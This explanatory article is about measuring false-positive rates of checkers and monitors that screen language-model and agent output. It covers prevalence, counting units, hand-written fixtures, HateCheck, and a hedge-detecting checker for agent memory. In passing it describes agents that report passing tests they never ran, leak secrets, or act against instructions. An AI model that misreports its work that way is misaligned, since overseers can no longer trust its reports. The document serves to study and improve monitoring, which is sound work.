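# Measuring an output checker's false-positive rate on text it was not designed on

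## What an output checker does and how its false alarms are counted

An output checker is a program that reads a language model's output and either flags it or lets it pass. A flag marks the output as breaking a rule, for instance by containing a customer's card number or citing a paper that does not exist. Companies and researchers place checkers between a model and whoever receives its text because nobody could read all of it first.

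Checkers also flag outputs that break no rule, and it is hard to establish how often. Developers usually test a checker on fixtures, which are short examples they write by hand and label with the expected verdict. Checkers tend to raise few false alarms on fixtures, but the same checker can do much worse on text collected for another purpose. Both results can be correct, partly for arithmetic reasons.

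The simplest checkers are pattern rules. A rule that flags any output with sixteen digits in a row, to catch card numbers, will also flag a sixteen-digit parcel number. Other checkers compare the output with a source. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that check a paper's references against bibliographic records. The most basic program only looks up each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article. More elaborate ones let a language model search several databases. Those models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although any single database lacks some real papers.

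Another kind of output checker is a trained classifier, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, which has learned from labelled examples to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that, averaged over several test sets, Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and missed 34.5% of violations, while WildGuard had a false-alarm rate of 13.1% and missed 10.9%.

Depending on the system, the operator may block a flagged output, have it rewritten, or hold it for a person to review. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a checker for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. The checker returns one of five verdicts for each proposed call: pass, monitor, verify, modify or block. For reference checkers, Kim and colleagues recommend using a flag only to prompt human review, because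 it amounts to an accusation against a named author. All the rates below give every false alarm equal weight, whether it takes up two minutes of a reviewer's time or ends a day's work.

### Verdict against truth

An output either breaks the rule or does not, and the checker either flags it or does not. That gives four cases.

| | Output breaks the rule | Output is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
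| Checker passes it | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The rates that matter are ratios of these counts:

- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the checker flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct, TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of real violations that the checker flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- Prevalence is the share of outputs in a given pool that really break the rule, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). It describes the pool and has nothing to do with the checker.

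For most rules, sorting outputs into the two columns takes adjudication, which means a person reads each output and decides whether the flag was correct. This requires a settled definition of the violation, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, it may be unclear whether a reference that names a real paper but the wrong conference counts as a fabricated citation. Kim and colleagues found that the answer changes which checker comes first in their ranking.

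*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a checking system for agents, warns that the block rate in a checker's operating logs is not an estimate of its false-positive rate, because the blocked items include real violations. But if violations are rare, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the share of all outputs that the checker blocks.

Some reinforcement learning uses a program to grade the model's answers, and the grades steer its training. In the literature on these graders, "false positive" has the opposite meaning from the one used for output checkers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) counts a false positive when a grader accepts a wrong answer, and divides by the number of wrong answers. Its deliberately faulty mathematics grader had a false-positive rate of 83%, meaning it accepted 83% of the wrong answers. For an output checker, "positive" means flagged,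 so accepting a bad output is a false negative. Anyone who read the 83% as a checker's false-positive rate would think the grader was too strict, when it was too lax.

### Why precision depends on the pool

Take a pool of N outputs. The number that break the rule is prevalence × N, and the checker catches a share of them equal to its recall, so there are prevalence × recall × N correct flags. The acceptable outputs number (1 − prevalence) × N, and the checker wrongly flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

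precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a checker with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% runs on 10,000 outputs. If half of them break the rule, it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 violations and 50 of the 5,000 acceptable outputs, so 4,000 of its 4,050 flags are correct, a precision of 98.8%. If only 1% break the rule, the same checker flags 80 of the 100 violations and 99 of the 9,900 acceptable outputs, so 80 of its 179 flags are correct, a precision of 44.7%.

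The same formula is easier to reason with as a ratio:

correct flags per false flag = (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × (recall / false-positive rate)

The first factor depends on the pool, and the second, which is 80 in the example, depends on the checker. Perfect recall would raise the second factor only to 100, which at 1% prevalence would raise precision from 44.7% to about 50%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise precision to about 62%. When violations are rare, nearly all the possible improvement in precision therefore comes from lowering the false-positive rate.

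A second naming problem is that "false-positive rate" is sometimes used for the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision. In the example, that share is 55% at 1% prevalence, though the checker flags only 1% of acceptable outputs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors concerned safe behaviour, and calls this a high "false-positive rate". The monitors could have flagged a large or a tiny share of safe behaviour, and a reader would need the prevalence and the recall to work out which.

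A test suite with equal numbers of good and bad examples is a sensible way to measure recall and the false-positive rate, because it has plenty of both kinds. Its precision figure, however, applies to a setting where half of all outputs break the rule. In HALLMARK's main development set, about 54% of the references are fabricated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of those and 5.0% of the valid ones, for a precision of about 92%. At a prevalence of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, the same two rates give a precision of about 16%, meaning about one in six flagged references is actually fabricated.

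A checker with high recall can still do little better than chance. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors for agents that act against instructions, and 8.1% of its cases are violations. A pattern-based detector caught 86% of the violations but also flagged 78% of the acceptable cases. Its precision was 8.9%, compared with the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random. If half the cases had been violations, its precision would have been 52%, and it could have looked like a crude but usable tool. A language model used as a judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6% on the original cases, which gave a precision of about 60%.

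Some researchers guard against test-set precision being applied to ordinary traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 for a pattern-based checker on deliberately difficult examples and warns against reading it as a rate for ordinary traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) recomputes precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. This works reasonably well if the assumption is close to the truth, but the 8% comes from the rate of malicious user requests, which is only a proxy for the rate of model misbehaviour.

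### One detector on three pools

This effect is rarely measured outside constructed test sets, because measuring it requires knowing whether each flag is correct. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where this was known. Their data are prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index rather than model outputs, but the logic is the same. A detector scanned the prices for the sudden moves that follow official economic news. It accepted a time window if the price moved within two minutes by more than ten times a standard deviation estimated from the preceding minutes. Official release dates then showed which accepted windows contained a real announcement.

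The detector ran on three pools of candidate windows. The first came from the calendar of Federal Reserve meetings, and every window in it held an announcement. The second covered the first Friday of each month, when the US employment figures usually appear. The third covered business days 6 to 16 of each month, a wide range meant to include the release of the monthly inflation figures.

| Pool | Candidate windows | Prevalence | Accepted | Real | Precision |
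|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve calendar | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6–16 | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

Someone who had validated the detector on the first two pools would have expected a precision of about 95.5% on the third. The measured precision was 18.3%. The detector fired on 36.1% of ordinary windows, and with that false-positive rate the formula gives a precision of 17.7%, close to the measured value. The rate was so high because of a bug in the detector, which compared a two-minute move with the typical variation over one second without scaling for the difference in duration.

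The formula's close fit is evidence only that the false-positive rate stayed about the same from pool to pool, because Huang and colleagues put in each pool's own prevalence and recall. Given those and the correct false-positive rate, the formula is true by definition. The rate was roughly stable. The counts imply about 35% on the business days and 31% on the Fridays, where only 36 windows had no announcement. The Federal Reserve pool had no such windows, so a detector that accepted everything would also have scored 100% there, and the perfect result gives no information about false alarms.

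Even an output checker's false-positive rate may not carry over to new text, because acceptable texts differ from one another. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1, checking references without looking them up, wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid references in the main set, which come almost entirely from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of valid references from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data. Predicting this increase would have required testing the checker on acceptable text of the kind it will be used on, because a correction for prevalence does not account for such differences.

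### Per sentence, per response or per task

All these rates count "outputs", and somebody has to decide what one output is. Researchers can score a checker per sentence, per response, per rule or per whole task, and the choice can turn a negligible rate into an alarming one. If a checker wrongly flags each acceptable item with probability p, and a task contains n such items, the chance of at least one false flag is

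1 − (1 − p)^n

provided the errors are independent. Take a checker that wrongly flags one acceptable sentence in a thousand. In a response of 20 sentences the chance of a false flag is 2%. In a task with 30 such responses, 600 sentences in all, it is 45%. Rules add up in the same way: fifty rules that each misfire on 0.1% of responses will together flag nearly 5% of them. Prevalence shifts with the unit as well, since one bad sentence makes a bad response, so all the rates in the precision formula have to use the same unit.

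Real errors are seldom independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studies a detector that reads an agent's internal activations just before the agent writes and predicts whether it will leak a secret. The detector is not quite an output checker, but its false alarms are counted the same way. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call and a median of 23 calls, independent errors would produce a false flag in about 69% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked the secret. The actual share was 59%, lower because flags clustered in the same episodes but still far above 5%.

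Shang and colleagues report false alarms per call and per episode for the same checkers. Clef-Flash wrongly flagged 4.69% of compliant calls but blocked at least one call in 12.15% of harmless episodes. On another test set, where episodes averaged about 15 calls, their own trained checker wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 harmless episodes, though 18 is too few for a dependable percentage.

Whether to count false alarms per call or per task depends on what a flag does. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If a flag stops the agent, the rate per task is the share of harmless tasks stopped, and lowering it means catching fewer leaks. At the lenient setting, Raghav's detector caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. With a threshold strict enough to halt only about one harmless episode in twenty, it caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes in time.

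The other option is to make each false alarm less disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. Its false-positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. At that rate, if errors were independent, there would be a 55% chance of at least one false block in 200 checked calls. The session therefore continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another approach. The system stops to ask a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

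## Test fixtures written alongside the rules

Anthropic measured its 0.4% false-positive rate on real tool calls made by employees. Other developers often have only a suite of fixtures, which they keep next to the rules and rerun after every change. A checker passes the suite if it flags every example labelled as a violation and none labelled as acceptable. Developers normally fix any failures before a release, so the result they publish is nearly always a full pass, with no false positives. How well that zero predicts the rate on other text depends on who wrote the examples and what they knew about the rules at the time.

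### What a full pass establishes

A fixture checks that a rule does what its author meant. If the author has misplaced a bracket in a pattern, a five-word example will expose the mistake within seconds. Later, the same fixture guards against regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. A short artificial example is better than a real response for both purposes because a failure has fewer possible causes. It also needs no adjudication, since the author decided whether it would be a violation when writing it.

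Dhuri's *Specification Before Generation* (2026) relied on fixtures for nine checkers of Python code. Dhuri tested whether language models write fewer defects when a 267-word statement of requirements precedes the task. Five models each did fifty tasks with and without the statement, which gave 500 outputs. Each checker looks for one kind of defect, such as money held in binary floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly, or passwords and keys written into the source code. Dhuri put precision before recall, so each checker was meant to flag only what would withstand a hostile reviewer's line-by-line scrutiny, even if it then missed real defects.

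Before any model wrote code, every checker had to flag eleven known-bad snippets and pass eleven known-good ones. Each task also had a weak solution, which had to trigger the checkers assigned to that task, and a strong solution, which had to pass all nine. All fifty pairs gave the specified results when Dhuri froze the checkers, and again when rerun later against the published versions. This is good practice because it fixed the checkers before anyone had results that might tempt them to make adjustments.

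The fixtures could not show how often the checkers misfire on code that models write, because the same person wrote the checkers and the known-good snippets. So Dhuri also read 18 of the study's 171 flags, drawn at random, and all 18 were correct. The conditions favoured the checkers, since the tasks invited the defects and only the checkers assigned to a task scored its outputs. Dhuri claims only that the audit found no false positives. In a follow-up, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) took eight of the nine checkers from the first study's dataset, ran them on new code written by coding agents, and on a blind reading judged all 31 of their flags false. A checker's precision can fall that far without any change to the checker if real defects become rare enough, and it would still pass every fixture in both settings.

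Fixtures are stronger evidence when a rule concerns only form. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents in sessions with simulated users. In part of the benchmark, the user wants a closing message in a fixed format, with set bullet points and at most 180 words. The format checker gave the specified result on all 133 fixtures, accepting 30 valid messages, rejecting 93 invalid ones and returning "unresolved" for ten that lacked the necessary evidence. The valid messages included one of exactly 180 words, and the invalid ones included one of 181. Other invalid messages had a missing bullet, a wrong label or an empty item. Because the length rule depends only on the word count, a fixture on each side of the limit comes close to settling how the checker treats length in any message.

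Wang and colleagues write that the checker enforces a format and that the result does not show whether the messages are true. They add that the 133 fixtures are not independently sampled tasks, so finding no false rejections among thirty valid messages does not measure a false-positive rate of zero. They also reran the checker on 35 recorded sessions and got the same verdicts as before, which shows that it is consistent, though a checker that repeated its old mistakes would also pass this test.

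### An invented rule with six fixtures

Many rules concern what a text means, but a pattern can only match words that tend to appear when the rule is broken. The following example, including its fixtures and figures, is invented.

Coding agents sometimes report that all tests pass when they have not run the tests. Suppose a developer writes a rule to catch this. The rule flags any message that contains "all tests pass" or "all tests are passing", in any capitalization, unless the session log shows a test run without failures after the last edit. The first phrase also matches "all tests passed". The developer then writes six fixtures, each with a message and a log.

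| Message | Session log | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass." | No test run | Flag |
| "All tests passed after the change." | Test run with two failures | Flag |
| "Refactoring is done. All tests are passing." | Clean test run, but before the last edit | Flag |
| "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass." | Clean test run after the last edit | Pass |
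| "I fixed the date parser but have not run the tests." | No test run | Pass |
| "Two tests still fail." | Test run with two failures | Pass |

The rule gets all six fixtures right. The fixtures are sensible and cover an outdated test run and an honest report of failure. A colleague reviewing the work would probably approve it.

Now take six responses for which nobody wrote a fixture. In each case the log contains no clean test run.

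| Kind of text | Response |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "The README still has a badge that reads 'all tests pass', which is out of date." |
| Negation | "I can't confirm that all tests pass, because the test runner isn't installed." |
| Plan | "I'll fix the two remaining failures and rerun until all tests pass." |
| Hypothetical | "If all tests pass on your machine, you can merge this." |
| Code comment | A deployment script with the comment "run only when all tests pass" |
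| Report of what someone else said | "Priya wrote in the ticket that all tests passed on Friday." |

The rule flags all six of these, even though the agent does not claim in any of them that the tests pass now. Each belongs to a false-positive class, a group of false positives with the same cause.

The fixtures could not have revealed this rule's false positives, so the suite's "zero false positives out of three" was certain before the developer ran it. If the code works as intended, the rule can only produce a false positive when an acceptable message contains the phrase and the log has no clean run. Two of the three acceptable fixtures do not contain the phrase, and the third has a clean run.

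The rule also tends to flag candid responses by mistake. It exempts an agent that has run the tests successfully, whatever its wording, but an agent that carefully says it has not run them, as in the example of negation, is much more likely to use the phrase and trigger the rule. A developer who rewarded agents for avoiding flags would discourage the candour that the rule was meant to protect.

### How rules and fixtures come to fit each other

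The gap between the suite and other text does not require carelessness. It follows from the ordinary way of maintaining a checker:

1. The author pictures the violation and writes both the rule and the known-bad fixtures from that picture.
2. The author then imagines near misses, meaning acceptable texts that resemble the violation, and adjusts the rule until it passes them. A near miss that the author fails to imagine is absent from the rule and from the fixtures alike.
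3. The checker goes into use, and somebody reports a false positive.
4. The author writes an exception to cover it and adds the reported text as a new known-good fixture.
5. The author reruns the suite, repairs anything the exception has broken and releases the new version once everything passes. The next report starts the cycle again at step 3.

The resulting suite is a co-evolved corpus, a test collection that its author revised alongside the rules, each in response to the other. The checker must pass every test before release, so every released version does, regardless of its false-positive rate on text the author has not seen.

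The invented rule can illustrate this over three rounds. Suppose it wrongly flags 24 of every 1,000 acceptable responses: eight plans, six negations, four hypotheticals, three code comments, two quotations and one report of what someone else said.

| Round | Exception added | Acceptable fixtures | False positives on the suite | False positives per 1,000 unseen acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
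| Start | None | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 | The phrase follows "until" | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| 2 | "Not" or a contraction such as "can't" comes earlier in the sentence | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | The phrase stands in quotation marks | 6 | 0 | 13 |

The first exception removes five of the eight plans. The author wrote it around the one reported sentence, and it does not cover "once all tests pass" or "so that all tests pass". The second removes four of the six negations and leaves texts such as "I doubt that all tests pass". After three rounds, the rate on unseen responses has nearly halved, so the repairs were worth making. But the suite's results don't reflect this improvement, because they would be the same zeros if the rate had stayed at 24 or gone up.

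Exceptions can also let violations through. After round 2, the checker passes "I did not touch the API, and all tests pass" even when the agent has run no tests, because "not" comes earlier in the sentence. The three known-bad fixtures contain no negation, so the whole suite still passes. As exceptions accumulate, the author has to foresee more of these side effects.

Dhuri documents two repairs for missed violations, one to the checker for exact comparisons of money and one to the checker for database queries. Both misses occurred during development and became permanent regression tests. A repair that makes a checker catch more can also make it flag acceptable code, and the known-good fixtures will reveal this only if one of them resembles that code.

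A report of no false positives on 400 acceptable fixtures is not strong evidence of a low false-positive rate. Many of those fixtures may be in the suite because an earlier version of the checker failed on them, and the developer then changed the rules until they passed. The size of the suite therefore reflects how much repair work the developer has done. Estimating the rate requires a held-out corpus, which is text that played no part in writing or adjusting the rules. Once the developer starts fixing the false positives found in that corpus, it is no longer held out.

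### An early measurement with grammar rules

Researchers measured this gap in grammar checkers long before anyone checked chatbot output. Miłkowski (2012), in *Automating rule generation for grammar checkers*, had a program learn correction rules from examples. The program tried simple replacements, such as changing one word into another when a certain word follows, and ranked them by how many words in the examples they corrected.

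The direct method's examples were texts in which someone had marked the errors. For English, these came from the small Holbrook corpus. The top-ranked rule changed every "Jame" to "James", which was right all 21 times in that corpus. A rule that replaced "two" with "to" was scored as right all ten times, but it was based on an annotation mistake in the corpus. Testing on the same corpus could not have exposed that mistake, because the rule's corrections matched the faulty labels.

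Miłkowski also tried a mixed method, taking only the pairs of words that writers had confused from the error corpus and planting those confusions in a large body of clean text. This gave the program many correct uses of each word to learn from. For Polish, the errors came from a much larger source, the revision history of the whole Polish Wikipedia. Miłkowski then ran the rules on general text, using the Brown corpus for English and a comparable corpus for Polish.

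| Language and method | Precision on the training corpus | Precision on other text |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 95.11% | 0% |
| English, mixed | 99.97% | 38.00% |
| Polish, direct | 80.14% | 0.34% |
| Polish, mixed | 100% | 34.65% |

The fall is partly because ordinary text contains far fewer errors than a corpus built to collect them, but that doesn't explain all of it. The Polish rules learned by the direct method flagged almost any occurrence of a confusable word, whether it was used correctly or not, and fewer than four in a thousand of their flags were correct. The English rules learned the same way found none of the errors in the Brown corpus.

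The size of the gap probably does not carry over to hand-written rules. A person knows that "cave" is a word, whereas the program learned to change it to "gave". Miłkowski also accepted every candidate rule, and notes that discarding those with little support might have raised precision but lowered recall. Still, Miłkowski gives the same warning about hand-written rules: even rule writers trained in linguistics have to run new rules over a corpus to make sure they do not raise very many false alarms. If the corpus is nearly free of errors, most matches must be false, so a rule with a great many matches is suspect even before anyone reads them.

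### What hand-written tests find that samples miss

Fixtures are still useful because they can cover rare cases that a random sample is likely to miss. Suppose one acceptable response in 2,000 quotes somebody else's claim about tests, and the checker wrongly flags every such response. A random sample of 1,000 acceptable responses has about a 61% chance of including none of them and so missing the error, but a single fixture containing such a quotation would reveal it.

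Researchers in language processing have long judged their programs on held-out test sets, usually part of a dataset kept back from training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) call the results a useful indicator but object that such sets are often not comprehensive and share the biases of the training data. They propose CheckList, a systematic method for writing tests by hand, modelled on the unit tests of software engineering. The tester goes through a list of abilities that a program should have, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes simple examples for each. Templates with interchangeable words turn one idea into hundreds of examples.

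The tests exposed failures that good overall scores had hidden. A model based on Google's language model BERT was 92.7% accurate on a standard dataset for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. But it failed 84.8% of examples like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 90% and 100% of them. Another test used sentences such as "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", in which the writer's own opinion should determine the answer. The five programs failed between 30% and 68% of these. The invented rule about passing tests makes similar mistakes because it also ignores negation and treats other people's statements as the writer's.

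A list of abilities also helps with the failure of imagination in step 2 of the cycle. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners who worked with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment program found new faults in it, although they had already tested it extensively. CheckList's inventors acknowledge that writing tests from scratch takes creativity and effort, and that the tests often cover little. *AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that others have since applied the approach to translation and clinical text, among other fields, but that the approach still depends heavily on human work.

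*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to programs that detect hate speech in online posts. It is especially relevant to false positives because 11 of its 29 tests consist of harmless text. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that detectors flag people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it. Each harmless example differs as little as possible from a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators judged every example. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped that example and everything generated from the same template. That left 3,728 examples, 1,165 of them harmless.

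The table shows the share of examples flagged by two BERT models and two commercial detectors, Perspective and SiftNinja. Higher figures are better in the first row, and the other two rows show false-positive rates.

| Type of example | BERT model 1 | BERT model 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of hatred | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
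| Hate quoted in order to denounce it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |

Three of the detectors flagged negated hate about as often as open hatred. SiftNinja scored much better on the harmless examples, but only because it flagged hardly anything. It would have ranked first on a suite of harmless text alone, so a suite needs known-bad fixtures as well as known-good ones.

HateCheck's fixtures are as artificial as any developer's, averaging about nine words, yet they revealed false-positive rates above 80%. Unlike a developer testing their own rules, Röttger and colleagues had not written the detectors, and they collected their cases from people who had seen such systems fail. Nobody had adjusted the detectors until they passed the suite. If a developer did that now, HateCheck would become part of that detector's co-evolved corpus, and a full pass would be weaker evidence.

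Even an independent suite does not give the false-positive rate in use. That rate is a weighted sum over the kinds of acceptable text:

false-positive rate = sum over all kinds of (share of acceptable outputs that are of this kind × share of this kind that the checker flags)

Fixtures can provide an estimate of how often a checker flags each kind of acceptable text that somebody has thought of. They can't show how common each kind is, because the author decides how many examples to write. Perspective flagged 96.2% of the negated hate in HateCheck. This weakness adds about 0.1 percentage points to the detector's overall false-positive rate if one acceptable post in a thousand is of that kind, and 4.8 points if one in twenty is. Finding out which is closer requires counting such posts in text that was not written as a test.

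Collected text also includes kinds of text that a suite leaves out on purpose. Röttger and colleagues began with 59 candidate tests and kept only those for which they could write examples with a clear label. They excluded humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Disputed cases cannot serve as fixtures because they have no agreed verdict, but a checker in operation still has to return a verdict on them.

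## One rule-based checker scored on its author's corpus and on other people's

A developer can measure how much their own test suite overstates a checker's performance by running the checker on text that other people collected and labelled. Kwon (2026) did this in *FACTWASH* with a rule-based checker of the same name. Kwon had first built a corpus alone, choosing the examples, writing the labels and then tuning the rules against both. Kwon reports that results on this corpus overstated the checker's performance four separate times. The later tests used biomedical papers, political news, machine-written summaries and business email.

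### What FACTWASH compares

Some AI agents keep a memory of short notes that a language model writes about past conversations. Suppose someone tells an agent, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the memory system stores a note that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026. The claim might be true, but nothing in the note shows that it began as hearsay, so an agent that reads it later may give Alice access she should not have.

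FACTWASH looks for such losses by comparing each stored sentence with its source. It first finds the source sentence that shares the most content words with the stored one. If no sentence is similar enough, it returns "uncheckable" rather than a pass. Otherwise it searches both texts for cues, which are words or phrases such as "not", "if", "reportedly" and "according to". Five of its checks concern the standing of a claim:

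| Check | What triggers a flag |
|---|---|
| Negation | The source denied something and the note asserts it |
| Condition | The source said "if" and the note leaves the condition out |
| Hedge | The source expressed doubt and the note does not |
| Attribution | The note no longer shows who made the claim |
| Time | The source gave a date and the note has none |

Two more checks cover figures, such as a total that no longer matches its parts. None of the seven checks requires a language model. An optional component, which Kwon calls the witness, prompts a model to judge whether a single sentence hedges or attributes its claim and to quote the words that do so.

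### Forty added terms

Kwon wrote a set of hedged and attributed phrasings to avoid the checker's word lists, then added forty terms to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%. On a second, similar set, which Kwon wrote afterwards and did not consult while adding the terms, recall was 14%, or two cases out of fourteen. This suggests that the forty terms fitted the phrasings Kwon had been looking at and hardly any others. The second set is very small and may have been somewhat harder, but neither explains a gap of 78 points.

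Three more rounds of additions to the list, this time with terms from other people's corpora, caught two more cases in the second set and raised recall to 29%. One was "sources say"; the list had already contained "said" and "says", but not "say".

A checker that relies on a language model has no word list to overfit, but its prompt can contain examples from the test set. Kwon wrote the first prompt for the witness while looking at the failures, and it included exact phrasings from the held-out set. The witness scored 100% with those examples and 93% without them.

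Even the honest score was a poor guide to performance on real notes. The witness can normally only cancel flags, so Kwon tried a version that could also add them, and it reached 93% recall on the adversarial phrasings. On notes that a memory system had produced, recall did not change, precision fell by seven points, and all three flags it added were wrong.

The adversarial phrasings were just as misleading about false alarms. Kwon compared FACTWASH with two of Anthropic's language models, which judged from each source and note whether the note would mislead a later reader. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

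| Test set | Checker | Bad notes flagged | Acceptable notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | FACTWASH | 15 of 26 | 0 of 20 |
| Adversarial | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 26 | 0 of 20 |
| Real notes | FACTWASH | 19 of 20 | 7 of 24 |
| Real notes | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Real notes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 24 |

On the real notes, FACTWASH wrongly flagged 29% of the acceptable ones, but it also caught three times as many bad ones as Haiku. On the adversarial set, it raised no false alarms in 20 acceptable notes, and those results alone would have suggested that Haiku was the better checker. Luck is unlikely to explain the absence of false alarms, because with a false-positive rate of 29% and independent errors, the chance of that result is about one in a thousand. More likely, the acceptable notes in the adversarial set were too unlike real ones to trigger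 the checker.

Haiku's results have a different cause. In their explanations, the models tended to approve a note because its core fact was intact, as it usually is when only the hedge is missing. Kwon acknowledges that a differently worded prompt might have produced better results.

A hand-built test set did stop one bad rule before release. Kwon wanted to catch notes that broaden a permission, such as "Alice can access the test server" stored as "Alice has server access". The obvious rule was to flag any noun that had lost its modifier, but it flagged 86 of 89 hand-built notes that should have passed, because ordinary shortening often drops modifiers. Flagging that many notes written to be acceptable is strong evidence against a rule, although passing them all would have been only weak evidence for it.

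### Closed and open classes of cue words

Kwon explains the failure of the forty terms by distinguishing closed from open classes of expressions. A closed class has a small, stable membership, and explicit negation cues such as "not" nearly form one. Hedging and attribution are open classes, because doubt and hearsay can be signalled in endless ways. FACTWASH missed phrasings such as "scuttlebutt", "overheard" and "my sense is".

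This predicts that a developer can finish the word list for a closed class, and that the list should then work on text it was not built for, but that a list for an open class will keep missing whatever its author did not think of. Paying for a language model therefore makes sense for open classes. Before testing on outside text, Kwon classed negation, conditions and time as closed, and hedging and attribution as open.

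The checker could be tested on text that other people had annotated. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) contains radiology reports and biological papers in which linguists marked the words that express negation or speculation. A related corpus added encyclopedia articles and news. For attribution, Kwon used *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News* (Newell, Margolin and Ruths), which covers 1,008 articles about the candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Its annotators marked who made each claim, what the claim was and which words linked the two.

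These collections contain 105,596 sentences, but the scores appear to cover only some of them, because Kwon took new terms from one part of the documents and scored the lists on another. A new term qualified if it matched at least ten further sentences and the annotators had marked the property in at least 60% of them.

| Property | Predicted class | Precision | Recall before new terms | Final recall |
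|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Closed | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Conditions | Closed | 61% | No term qualified | 67% |
| Hedges | Open | 89% | 47% | 66% |
| Attribution | Open | 91% | 42% | 49% |

The negation results matched the prediction. Three terms qualified, and there were no more to add. The longer search for hedges and attributions still missed many of both. The list found two thirds of the hedges, so Kwon's description of recall for both categories as stalling near half fits attribution better than hedging.

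The checker may have missed some attributions because it and the corpus define attribution differently. Newell and colleagues count intentions, beliefs and feelings as well as statements, so "Sally plans to run for president" is an attribution in their corpus. A checker for lost hearsay has less reason to look for a sentence like that than for "someone told me".

Conditions fit the theory badly because their class is supposedly closed, yet their list had lower precision than the list for either open class. Precision was low because the listed words have other uses. "Subject to" usually means "liable to", "assuming" can be a plain verb, as in "assuming command", and the "if" in "we tested if X held" means "whether". Kwon narrowed three terms and raised precision from 55% to 61%. The number of possible cues therefore limits recall, while false positives depend more on how often the listed words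 mean something else.

How often a word like "or" signals a hedge depends on the kind of text. Vincze and colleagues found that "or" expressed speculation in 98.08% of its uses in clinical reports, where a doctor might write "viral or reactive airways disease", but in only 8.85% of its uses in abstracts of scientific papers. A rule that treats every "or" as a hedge would therefore be right almost every time in the reports but wrong more than 90% of the time in the abstracts. They also found hedges harder to detect than negation, because hedges have more possible cue words and those words are more ambiguous. Their annotators also agreed less often about hedges than about negation.

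Kwon then tested whether a language model could close the gap, using 200 held-out sentences for hedging and 200 for attribution. Half the sentences in each set contained a cue. The model raised recall from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attribution. Judging from the precision figures, the hedge list wrongly flagged about 2% of the sentences without a cue, and the model about 3%. For attribution, the rates were about 8% and 9%. At least on single sentences, the model found many more cues while raising the false-positive rate by only about one percentage point.

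Precision for the same word lists changed between the full test documents and these balanced samples, as expected from the precision formula. It rose from 89% to 97% for hedges and fell from 91% to 85% for attribution. Sampling half and half made hedges more common than they normally are. It probably made attributions rarer, since Newell and colleagues found one attribution for every 32 words of political news.

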